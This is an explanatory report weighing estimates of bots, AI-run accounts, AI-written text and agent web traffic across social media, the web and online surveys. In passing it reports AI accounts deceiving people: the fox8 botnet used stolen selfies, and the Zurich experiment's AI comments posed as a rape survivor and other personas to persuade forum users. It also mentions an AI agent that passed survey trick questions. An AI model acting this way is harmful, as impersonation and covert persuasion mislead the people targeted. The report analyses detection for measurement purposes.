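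Independent studies give figures higher than 5%, as the cybersecurity researcher Andrea Stroppa argued in *Musk Will Take Questions from Twitter Employees—Twitter Should Answer His* during the dispute. But a tool like Botometer gives a high figure even when bots are rare, because it mistakes some people for bots. Varol's program flagged 15% of the accounts that labellers had judged human and missed 11% of those they had judged bots. If 5% of accounts were bots, a program with those error rates would flag about 19% of all accounts, and three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to people. The 15% is probably too high for ordinary accounts, because the team chose its 3,000 profiles evenly across the range of scores and so included many borderline cases. But even with a false-positive rate of 5%, the program would flag about 9% of accounts when 5% were bots, and 9% is the bottom of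 Varol's range.

*Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023) collected every tweet from a single day and found that nearly 20% of 40 million active accounts scored above 0.5 for bot-like behaviour. A site with 20% bots would give that result if the scoring were perfect, but so would a site with 5% bots and Varol's error rates. The researchers concluded that a fair assessment requires complete access to Twitter's internal database.

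The share of accounts counted as bots also depends on the score cut-off. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) ran a newer detector on a public sample of 100 Twitter accounts, and 16% scored above 0.5 but only 6% above 0.7. The highest scorers had blank profiles and almost no followers or posts, which fits a crude bot but also a person who signed up and never came back. *BotPercent* (2023) tested nine detectors, and the most accurate, Botometer, classified 75.5% of accounts correctly.

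Bots' share of posts is also larger than their share of accounts, though the gap may be modest. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* cites a labelled Twitter data set in which bots averaged 305 tweets each, about 1.3 times the average of 231 for people. At that ratio, bots that made up 5% of accounts would write 6.4% of posts. The ratio is partly circular because detectors treat a high posting rate as one sign of a bot. Varol and colleagues found that their program wrongly flagged some unusually active people as bots.

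### What the companies publish now

According to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation, fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth.

Fake accounts are not always automated. Meta's definition in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes accounts created to break the site's rules and personal profiles set up for a business or a pet. It therefore covers a scammer who types by hand under a false name. In 2025 Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The definition may not cover someone who opens an account in their own name and lets a chatbot write all the posts.

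Meta also publishes the number of fake accounts it acts against, which was 692 million in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. These totals don't show what share of accounts are fake, because they include accounts that existed only briefly. Facebook has more than 3 billion monthly users, according to Social Media Today, so a 5% fake rate means about 150 million fake accounts are active at any one time. Meta acted against about seven times that many in the fourth quarter, so most of them can't have lasted long. Meta says it detects many within minutes of their creation. The totals also vary widely from year to year. PPC Land reports a count by VAB, an advertising trade group, of 6.5 billion accounts banned in 2019, 2.62 billion in 2023, 4.33 billion in 2024 and 3.5 billion in 2025. VAB compared the 2025 total with 43% of the world's population, but accounts can't be equated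 with people because a single spammer can open thousands.

Meta estimates the share by having staff review a limited sample of accounts, which it does not release. Such figures can change when staff label samples differently. For example, Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to new training for its reviewers. It has also said it will start using AI tools to measure how common rule-breaking content is, so shares for 2026 may not be comparable with those for 2025.

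In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a press release of 3 December, the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to detect fake accounts that scammers create to post adverts in bulk, often automatically. Meta can still reply. The accusation concerns everyday enforcement, and the staff who review Meta's sample may recognise accounts that its automatic systems miss.

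X, called Twitter until 2023, mostly announces how many accounts it removes. In April 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, said it was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, or about 300,000 a day, according to Social Media Today. Fortune (2018) reported that Twitter had suspended as many as a million accounts a day that year. The drop could mean fewer bots or weaker detection.

In July 2026 Bier announced that X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically (*X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, The News International, 2026). Some of the spammers were using Grok, the chatbot built into X, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. The 42,000 accounts equal about 0.02% of the 229 million daily users Twitter had in 2022. This is a lower limit because it includes only accounts that X caught.

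A month later X reported a farm of 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which had posted against AI data centres in the United States, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. X blamed these bots for fuelling the public backlash against data centres. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reported that a Clemson University researcher found most of them had received no likes, replies or reposts. A count of bot accounts can greatly overstate how much of what people see comes from bots.

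TikTok and LinkedIn also publish counts of the fake accounts they remove, which have the same limits as Meta's.

Outsiders can get less data from the platforms than they once could. Varol's team used a stream of about 10% of all public tweets. In 2023 X ended free access to its data, and Reddit restricted access to its own. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The outside estimates for Twitter therefore mostly describe the site before Musk bought it and before most spammers had access to a capable chatbot.

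### Accounts run by language models

Researchers found one early network of AI accounts because some of its bots posted ChatGPT's refusals, which its operators had failed to filter out. These refusals often include the phrase "as an AI language model". In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for the phrase between October 2022 and April 2023 and found it in posts from 9,112 accounts. Some of these accounts repeatedly linked to the same three suspicious websites, and the researchers traced 1,140 accounts to a single network, which they named fox8 after one of the sites. The accounts used stolen selfies, promoted cryptocurrency, and followed and replied to one another. They had an average of 74 followers each.

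The phrase was a poor sign that a bot was posting. The researchers checked 100 of the 9,112 accounts by hand and judged that 76 belonged to people posting or retweeting something ChatGPT had written. If the network's operator had filtered out the refusals, the search would have missed the whole network. Fox8 is therefore evidence that such networks existed in 2023, but not of how common they were.

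Text detectors would have struggled to find the fox8 botnet. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) measured how often a detector gives a randomly chosen AI post a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, which guessing would do half the time. The paper's best detector did so 97% of the time on the paper's own test data and 71% of the time on a data set built from fox8. Six older detectors managed between 54% and 62% on the fox8 data.

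A 2025 scandal on Reddit showed that AI accounts can also take part in long arguments. From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts for about four months in r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted roughly 1,700 comments. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, a second model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their posting history.

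The forum's moderators, who had not agreed to the experiment, revealed it in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers dropped their plan to publish. In a draft, they reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, and that nobody in the forum had suggested that AI might be writing them. They also said that a team member had reviewed every comment before it was posted, so the accounts were not AI agents running on their own.

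Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit but meant only for AI agents, has the opposite problem, since some of its supposed agents may be people. Soon after its launch in January 2026, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reported more than two million registered agents and described the site as having no human users in the loop. But *Let There Be Claws* (2026) noted that Moltbook had weak or absent checks on whether a person or an agent was running an account. The security company Wiz, which found the site's database open to anyone, counted only about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents each on average, and found that people could post while posing as agents.

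The number of registered accounts on Moltbook is therefore a poor measure of how many agents were active on it, and a worse measure of how many people ran them. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that attention was also uneven, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of the upvotes. Meta bought the site in March 2026.

There seems to be no published estimate of what share of accounts on any large platform were run by language models in 2025 or 2026. The closest figures are counts of removals, such as X's 42,000. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* predicts that detectors that rely on what an account posts will gradually get worse as AI-run bots spread, and it advises platforms to make sure their detectors also work on behaviour alone.

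### AI text on Medium, Quora and Reddit

There are more measurements of AI text than of AI accounts. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a detector called OSM-Det and ran it on 1.17 million Medium articles, 245,000 Quora answers and 982,000 Reddit comments, all from January 2022 or later.

| Site | Flagged, January 2022 | Highest month | Flagged, last month studied | False-positive rate |
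|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.8% | 37.0% (October 2024) | 37.0% (October 2024) | 1.8% |
| Quora | 2.1% | 39.0% (August 2023) | about 20% (October 2024) | 1.4% |
| Reddit | 1.3% | 2.95% | 2.5% (July 2024) | 1.7% |

The paper's summary reports Quora's rise from 2.06% to 38.95% but omits the later fall of almost half. The team suggests that Quora's launch of its own chatbot service, Poe, caused the peak and that users then lost interest in it, but the paper does not test this directly.

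False positives have little effect on the estimates for Medium and Quora, because the flagged shares there are much larger. On Reddit they account for most of what the detector flagged. The correction formula for imperfect tests, with a sensitivity of 98%, lowers Reddit's share from 2.45% to about 0.8%.

In a balanced sample of Medium articles, those that OSM-Det flagged as AI received 69 likes on average, against 128 for the rest. If those averages held in October 2024, the 37% of articles with AI text received about 24% of the likes.

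On Reddit, two other teams used different detectors and also found little AI text. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied 51 large communities from 2022 to 2024. To avoid false positives, they excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), which left 9 million of 38 million, and counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector was at least 99% confident. They describe AI text as marginal overall, with monthly peaks of up to 9% in some communities, and concentrated among a small fraction of users. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports that the commercial detector GPTZero flagged less than 1% of 3,000 Reddit comments from 2024, each at least 100 words long.

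The peaks are somewhat suspect. La Cava and colleagues found one of the highest, 8.46%, in r/teenagers, and they describe AI use there as consistently high in every period they studied. The first period began in January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT came out. If the rate was high throughout, many of the flags in r/teenagers were probably false.

The detectors may also have missed AI text, which would make these shares too low. OSM-Det and Fast-DetectGPT, the detector La Cava and colleagues used, were two of the six older detectors that did little better than chance on the fox8 tweets. Fast-DetectGPT should have done better on the Reddit comments La Cava and colleagues kept, which are much longer than tweets, but nobody knows by how much. These shares would also not reveal a small, deliberate operation. The Zurich experiment's 1,700 comments equal about 0.1% of the 1.45 million long comments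 that La Cava and colleagues examined in five discussion forums, including r/changemyview. All three Reddit datasets end in 2024.

### Pew's count of web pages

The best record over time covers the public web. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (August 2026) used Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the web about once a month. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in all. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and flagged any page that scored 0.2 or more. This threshold is low enough to include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot substantially edited.

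In July 2026 the detector flagged 10% of pages. The table shows the average share of pages flagged in the first half of each year, by type of web address.

| First half of | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2023 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 2025 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
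| 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The first two rows date from before ChatGPT, so they show the detector's false-positive rate, about 1% for .com and about half that for .edu and .gov. If the rate hasn't changed, false positives make up about one percentage point of the 10% flagged in 2026.

AI text that the detector misses affects the estimate more. Visokay and colleagues measured sensitivities of 0.899 and 0.725 for an open version of Pangram. With these values, the correction formula estimates the true share in July 2026 at about 10% and 13%, respectively.

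Both figures are well below Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% for August 2026. The two studies used versions of the same detector, and correcting Pew's figure for missed text adds at most about three points, so most of the difference probably comes from which pages and languages each team sampled.

The figures for .edu and .gov are based on few pages. The .gov figure was 1.6% in 2025 (9 of 536 pages) and 0.8% in 2026 (5 of 669), so the apparent fall could easily be chance. University and government sites clearly use much less AI text than .com sites, but the Pew study's ratio, "ten times less", is rough.

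The researchers could not tell how many of the 10% of pages flagged in July 2026 had existed for years. About 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot carry a publication date in their code. The detector flagged 35% of the dated pages published after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that the dated pages are not a random sample of the web.

If the detector flagged 35% of all pages published after ChatGPT's release and 1% of older ones, an overall share of 10% would mean that about a quarter of the pages in the snapshot were new. If half were new instead, the flagged share of new pages would be about 19%. So the 35% may be right for pages with dates, such as news articles and blog posts, but much too high for pages without them.

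Pew compares its 35% with the result of another study. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal and colleagues) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, according to FlowingData's summary (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because Dolezal and colleagues counted websites, while Pew counted pages, and a site can have thousands of pages. Pew's figure also averages over everything published since late 2022, including 2023, when AI text was rarer, so its share for pages published in 2026 alone should be higher.

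Pew also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the open one on 96% of them. By Pew's figures, the two would have agreed on about 90% by chance, because both left most pages unflagged. Of the pages that one detector flagged, the other flagged roughly six in ten. The two still flagged similar shares overall, because each flagged some pages that the other didn't. The commercial detector also flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, which supports the interpretation that the 1% of early pages flagged by the open detector were false alarms.

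Common Crawl can reach only public pages, so Pew's sample probably contains little from sites that require a login, such as Facebook. The sample also counts every page once, regardless of how many people read it.

### Who posts AI text

Even a perfect detector identifies only how someone produced a text, and can't show who decided to post it. Sun and colleagues trained OSM-Det partly on Medium articles that people had written and a language model had polished, and labelled these as AI text. A blogger who asks ChatGPT to fix an article's grammar can therefore add to the 37%, even though the blogger chose the subject, wrote the first draft and decided to publish.

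Institutions produce AI text too. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* reports that GPTZero, an AI-text detector, flagged 1.6% of press releases from United Nations country offices in 2022, 12.5% in 2023 and as many as 20% in 2024. The researchers suspect that some of the rise comes from staff using AI to translate into English. These figures measure AI-written text and don't show that AI agents run the press offices.

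Checking for AI text can also miss automated accounts, since they need not post any. Retweets and quotes of other accounts made up 38% of the fox8 bots' posts. A text detector would miss a bot that only reposts what people have written, yet the bot could still make an unpopular opinion look popular. Simple bots of this kind were already common when Varol and colleagues made their estimate.

AI agents can also use websites without posting anything, and may read pages, compare prices or collect text for training a model. Counts of accounts or posts don't include this activity, but the companies that carry web traffic can see some of it because each visit sends a request.

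## Do bots really make up most web traffic?

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote on X that bots had "passed human traffic online for the first time in the Internet's history". He attributed this to fast-growing "agentic traffic" and said he had not expected it until 2027. Cloudflare's network delivers websites to visitors and protects the sites from attacks. About a fifth of all websites use it, according to PiunikaWeb's *Cloudflare bot traffic overtakes humans* (2026). Cloudflare Radar, the company's public dashboard, showed that bots made 57.5% of requests and people made 42.5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online, Cloudflare boss laments* (2026).

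Some of the press took "bots" to mean AI agents, as in SiliconANGLE's headline *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026). But Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, including search-engine crawlers and programs that check whether a site is running. Prince encouraged the confusion by writing that bot, crawler and agent all mean the same thing, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*.

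### One page, many requests

A browser gets a file from a website by sending the site's server a request in a format called HTTP. Opening one news article takes many requests. The first fetches the page's HTML, the file that holds its text and structure, and the rest fetch pictures, fonts, scripts and so on. A program that collects only the text can stop after the first request.

Prince's figure counts only requests for HTML. Cloudflare (2026) added a file-type filter to Radar's bot chart on 20 May, two weeks before his post. Bots made 34.8% of all requests in June, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which takes its monthly figures from Radar.

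Both numbers can be right if people request more files per HTML page than bots do. Suppose people request 30 files in total for each HTML page they open, and bots request 12. Bots make 57.5 of every 100 HTML requests and people make 42.5, so bots request 690 files and people request 1,275. Bots then make 35% of all requests.

The HTML count is closer to the number of pages opened, which is what a publisher cares about. It misses video and most activity in phone apps, which usually receive data in other formats. Neither count covers websites that don't use Cloudflare, and the share of bot traffic differs a lot between sites. News UK, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*, found that about 20% of its traffic over six months was not human, and it blocked 6% of all its traffic as malicious (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *News UK finds one in five website visits came from bots*).

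Bots' share of requests also varies by country, and the variation has little to do with the people living there. In June, bots made 76.6% of requests from Singapore and 11.8% from Mexico. TechnologyChecker points out that the countries with the highest shares are hubs for data centres, where bots run.

### How Cloudflare labels a request

A server receives a request but cannot observe who or what is behind it, as Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains, so the company has to guess. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). One system compares each request with known fingerprints of automated software. A machine-learning model, which produces most of the scores, estimates the chance that a person is behind the request from details such as what the browser discloses about itself. A small script in the page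 can also check for browsers that software is running without a visible window. Radar counts requests that score below 30 as bot traffic and the rest as human, according to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*.

Neither page gives error rates, so outsiders can't correct the shares with the formula used for survey tests. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a University of Bamberg study found detection systems wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic. If Cloudflare mislabelled people that often and caught every bot, the true bot share of HTML requests in June would be between 50% and 54%.

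Cloudflare surely misses some bots, and it is especially likely to miss AI agents, because an assistant that runs in a person's own browser sends requests much like that person's. Lee and Elmore report in a Cloudflare blog post, *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, that behaviour often shifts from human to agent and back within one visit, for example when a shopper picks the goods and leaves the checkout to an assistant. Counting such a visit as entirely human or entirely agent would be wrong.

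The labels also change over time. On 24 September 2026 the bot share of all requests jumped two percentage points to 39.6%, and it stayed there for the rest of the month. TechnologyChecker found the same jump on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated. Lee and Elmore had written that a new, self-updating scoring model was coming soon. That model may be the cause, but Cloudflare has not explained the jump.

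### Had bots only just passed people?

flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a blog post, objects that Prince presented an HTML-only figure as a fact about the whole internet, when Cloudflare's own dashboard had people making about two-thirds of all requests. That objection is correct, although "lying" is a strong word for choosing the narrower of two real measurements. Mixing them up has misled readers, however. FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) quoted Cloudflare's figure of about 30% for all requests. Nine months later, FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) set that 30% beside Prince's claim and asked whether bots would reach 90% next year. The like-for-like change was from about 30% to 35%.

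The larger problem is the phrase "for the first time". *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) had already published HTML shares for 2025 and warned that they would differ from Radar's figures for all file types. The 2026 edition had not appeared by early December.

| Requests counted | Period | Bots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML only | 2025 average | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| HTML only | 2 December 2025 | 53% | 47% |
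| HTML only | early June 2026 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| All types | July to September 2025 | 30.1% | 69.9% |
| All types | June 2026 | 34.8% | 65.2% |
| All types | July to September 2026 | 35.5% | 64.5% |

The 2025 average comes from PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*, which drew on Belson's review. By that measure, bots already made most HTML requests in 2025, and their share in June 2026 was one percentage point higher.

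Non-AI bots made half of all HTML requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people. Their lead reached 25 points in the first days of June, so people made at most 37.5% of requests and bots of all kinds made at least 62.5%, a larger majority than the one Prince announced a year later. Bots could have passed people in spring 2026 only if people had made more than half of requests again at some point after early December, and Cloudflare has published nothing showing that they did.

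Bots' share rose 4.5 points between December 2025 and June 2026, but the December and June figures each cover only a day or so. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) reported that the share had been as high as 62% in the week before Prince's post and was around 56% at the time of writing. That difference of about 6 points is larger than the rise from December to June.

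The series for all requests is better evidence of growth. It rose by 5.4 points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, and only about a third of a point of that came from the jump in late September. Bot requests therefore grew about 28% more than human ones over the year. HUMAN Security, a company that protects websites from bots, reports a similar difference among its customers in 2025, when automated traffic grew by more than 23% and human traffic by about 3%, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026).

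### How much of the bot traffic is AI

According to Belson's review, AI bots made 4.2% of HTML requests on average in 2025. Googlebot, which collects pages both for Google's search engine and for training its AI, made another 4.5%, and other bots made 47.9%.

Most AI bots were collecting text to train models. Cloudflare's closest category to AI agents is "user action", which covers visits a chatbot makes because someone asked it a question. These visits grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, but at one point there were 32 training requests for each of them. They made up 3.7% of AI crawling from July to September 2026, according to TechnologyChecker. flyingpenguin argues that agents can't have caused the increase because this category is so small.

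The category may leave out a lot, though. In September 2026, Claude-User, which fetches pages for users of Anthropic's chatbot, made 5.7% of requests from all verified bots (those whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed). That is hard to reconcile with the category's 3.7% share of AI crawling unless the category excludes Claude-User. Anthropic's share of verified-bot requests had risen from under 2.6% in May to 12.7% in June, which TechnologyChecker thinks reflects new labelling more than new traffic. Agents may therefore be a larger part of bot traffic than the category suggests, but Cloudflare has published nothing showing that they caused bot traffic to exceed human traffic.

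### Thales and HUMAN Security

NORC's review of survey fraud cited a figure of nearly half from Imperva, a security company owned by the French technology group Thales. Thales's 2026 report put bots at 53% of traffic and dated the crossover to 2023, as Osmonbekov describes. The previous edition, with data for 2024, had 51%, and a rise of two points doesn't look like a sudden takeover by agents. Thales measures traffic to the websites and apps it defends, and TechnologyChecker notes that bots concentrate on what such companies protect, including login pages and checkouts. The figure is therefore a better measure of sites with a bot problem than of the web as a whole.

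HUMAN Security's 2026 report covers more than a quadrillion interactions with the sites of about 1,200 customers. Its most quoted figure is that traffic from AI agents grew by 7,851% in a year, or nearly 80-fold. After that growth, agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. Over the whole year, training crawlers made up 68% of AI-driven traffic, and scrapers, which collect things like prices for immediate use, made up 32%.

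Percentage growth means little when the starting point is close to zero. A website that goes from 2 agent visits one year to 159 the next has grown its agent traffic by 7,850%. If AI-driven traffic as a whole roughly tripled over the same period, agents started at about 0.06% of it. Another year of such growth would give agents more traffic than all AI systems together produced in December 2025.

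Multiplying HUMAN's 1.7% by Cloudflare's 4.2% gives a rough estimate that recognisable AI agents made about 0.07% of HTML requests in late 2025, or one in 1,400. The two companies have different customers and definitions, and neither counts agents that pass for people, so the true share could easily be several times higher.

HUMAN Security's monthly *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that agent traffic rose 27% in August 2026 to a new high. Growth was faster in 2025, averaging about 44% a month. Twelve months of growth at August's rate would multiply traffic by about 18, compared with about 80 at the 2025 rate.

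The mix of agents also changed quickly. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, had the largest share at 40.7%, down nearly seven points from July even though its traffic grew by about 9%. ChatGPT Agent's share rose from 6% to 19.8% as its traffic roughly quadrupled. HUMAN suggests that it gained users from the Atlas browser, which OpenAI closed on 9 August. A surge in one product's traffic can mean that people moved to it from another.

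These companies all sell products that help websites detect or control bots. Cloudflare also lets site owners charge AI crawlers for access, though The Decoder says the service has not caught on. Prince wrote that the web's future was "pay to crawl". HUMAN's monthly report ends with an offer to demonstrate its tool for managing AI agents. The commercial interest seems to affect which number gets publicity more than it affects the data, since Cloudflare publishes the 35% figure on the same dashboard as the 57.5%.

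### From requests to people

Even a perfect count of agents' requests would not show how many people use agents, because an agent may open far more pages than a person would for the same task. The formula that converts a share of accounts into a share of posts also works here, with *p* as agents' share of browsing tasks and *k* as the ratio of an agent's requests to a person's on the same task. If agents do 1% of tasks (*p* = 0.01) and make 100 times as many requests per task as people (*k* = 100), they make about half of all requests.

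The ratio could be higher still. According to an NBC News story reposted by the blogger intuitivefred888 (2026) in *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows*, a person might browse five websites before buying something, while an AI service might browse 5,000. At that ratio of 1,000, agents would need to do only 0.1% of tasks to make half of all requests. The table uses the formula in reverse to calculate agents' share of tasks from their share of requests.

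| Agents' share of requests | 10 times as many requests per task | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Nobody has published a measured value for *k*, and it differs between tasks. Comparing prices across the web may take thousands of requests, while summarising one article takes about as many as a person reading it. The ratio also changes with the product. If a new version of an agent checks twice as many pages before answering, its requests double even if the number of users stays the same.

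The share of tasks done by agents also doesn't show how many people use them. Agents would do 1% of tasks if every internet user handed over one task in a hundred, or if 1% of users handed over all their tasks and the rest handed over none. Traffic logs don't show whether agent use is spread out or concentrated in this way.

They are more useful for showing what agents are doing and when that changes. In August 2026, 80% of the agent activity that HUMAN saw was on product and search pages, a category that includes reading articles, and only 2.1% was at checkout. These shares depend on who buys HUMAN's software. Online shops, media companies and travel sites received 98.5% of the agent traffic it recorded, so agents filling in questionnaires would barely appear in its data.

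## What keeps AI agents out, and at what cost?

Survey companies can decide whom to admit before they ask any questions, whereas websites have to guess who sent each request. Survey companies place barriers at several points, from the first invitation to the final payment. Each barrier costs money or turns away some genuine people. Several do little to stop a panel member who passes every check and then hands a survey to an agent.

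### The invitation and the ID check

Recruiting by random address is the strictest barrier, because people cannot volunteer or open multiple accounts. Members can still use AI once they have joined. "They could, but what matters is scale," says Courtney Kennedy, who led Pew's work on methods, in Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* Dutwin (2026), who runs one such panel, NORC's AmeriSpeak, goes further in *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research*, calling these panels "inoculated against fraud". Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for Verasight, a survey firm that sells both kinds of sample, point out in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that there is no evidence yet on how common AI fraud is in these panels. The design limits how many answers one cheat can submit, but the share of answers that come from AI is unknown.

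This method is expensive, and few people who are invited take part. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for a survey of 3,488 adults, 126 of whom answered by telephone. Enns and Marshall argue that the 2–3% of people who take part are unlikely to resemble the rest. One probability survey that Enns ran shortly before the 2020 US election put Joe Biden 20.8 points ahead, overstating his lead by more than 16 points.

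Opt-in panels have a similar problem, since people who sign up differ from people who don't. Pew's 2023 comparison found opt-in samples about half as accurate as probability samples. Enns and Marshall object that two of its three opt-in samples came from marketplaces. In their analysis of 2024 election polls, the two kinds of sample came within about a point of each other.

Opt-in companies can check identity documents instead. CloudResearch's *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research*, from November 2025, says that everyone who joins its Connect platform must show government ID and a matching selfie. It also reports "zero confirmed cases" of autonomous agents in a year when the company reviewed 300 million surveys. That count excludes any agents that CloudResearch did not recognise.

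An ID check makes it hard to sign up as an invented person, but an agent's operator can still buy or borrow a real person's account. Faking the selfie used in the check may also become easier. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) lists selfie checks and live video calls among the defences that may fail against capable AI, exclude people or invade their privacy. It urges standards bodies to reconsider how far to trust selfies.

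Verasight verifies members by phone number instead of ID card. According to its *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), members must confirm a US mobile number with a paid carrier, which rules out free internet numbers such as Google Voice. The company also compares members' details with public records such as the voter file.

Dutwin says most vendors can't verify everybody, because some people ignore a request for a video call or don't appear in voter records. He adds that vendors seem to verify only their core panel and often go outside it to find enough members of small groups. He gives no figures for this, and his own panel competes with these vendors.

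### Account and device records

A first-party platform can monitor accounts after people join. Gordon thinks most platforms would find an agent "trivial to catch" if it used a newly invented account, which has no history. If an established member hands their account to an agent, the account already has a history, but a browser check might detect the change.

Collecting these records requires a lot of surveillance. CloudResearch collects device details, session recordings, mouse movements and typing rhythms. Verasight checks that members answer from the place where they registered and aren't using a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. People who travel or use a VPN for privacy may fail these checks. Two honest members of one household can also look like one person with two accounts, because they share an internet address.

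### Pew's test of three screens

The best evidence on screening comes from Mercer, who tried three methods on the same 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024.

- **Trap questions** asked about four nearly impossible things. For example, 6% of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up, and 9% said they had received money in 2023 from a federal railroad agency that closed in 1920.
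- **Sentry**, CloudResearch's screening service, asks a few questions before the survey starts and examines the respondent's device, browser and location. Pew let people who failed continue, so that it could see what their answers would have added.
- **Voter-file matching** kept only people whose name, address, age and sex matched a record in a commercial database of American voters.

Pew could not tell for certain which respondents were bogus, so it compared three signs of bad data before and after each screen. It counted people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, which hardly anyone would do truthfully. It also counted open-ended answers that were gibberish, off the subject or apparently written by AI. It varied the order of answer options between respondents, because careless respondents tend to pick whatever is near the top.

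| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a bad open answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average boost from being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Voter-file matching removed the most people and made the data worse. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, so about 5,700 of the 7,137 people it removed had declined to do so. Those who declined were better respondents. Only 3% of them said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who gave their details.

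Matching respondents to the file did not reduce the share of yes-sayers. Among those who gave details, it was 12% both before and after the match. Mercer concludes that a fair number of bogus respondents supplied details that matched, though perhaps not their own. An AI agent's operator could do the same.

The other two screens worked about equally well, but Sentry removed nearly three times as many people. Two of the three measures make the screens look better than they are. Trap questions remove people who say yes to unlikely things, which necessarily reduces yes-saying, and Sentry includes its own open question. The order effect is the fairest measure, and the four free trap questions did slightly better on it than Sentry. Sentry's extra 3,400 removals therefore probably included many genuine people.

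Trap questions flagged respondents who said they were Hispanic at a rate 22 percentage points higher than non-Hispanic white respondents. Many of the flagged respondents who said they were Hispanic probably were not, so deleting them should make results for Hispanic adults more accurate, but it also removes genuine Hispanic respondents who misread a question.

Screening can also make a headline figure less accurate. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, close to Trump's actual win of about two points. Harris led by 3 points after the trap questions, 6 after Sentry and 7 after voter-file matching. The genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones had offset this by tending to say they had voted for the winner.

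This is better evidence about careless and dishonest people than about agents. Pew ran the survey before commercial browser agents were widely available, and Westwood's agent later passed nearly all the trick questions he gave it.

### Review across studies, and payment

A platform can see hundreds of sets of answers from each person, while a researcher sees only one. Verasight checks whether a member's age, voter registration or family size changes implausibly from one survey to the next. Repeated checks can also make up for a test that is too weak to judge a single answer.

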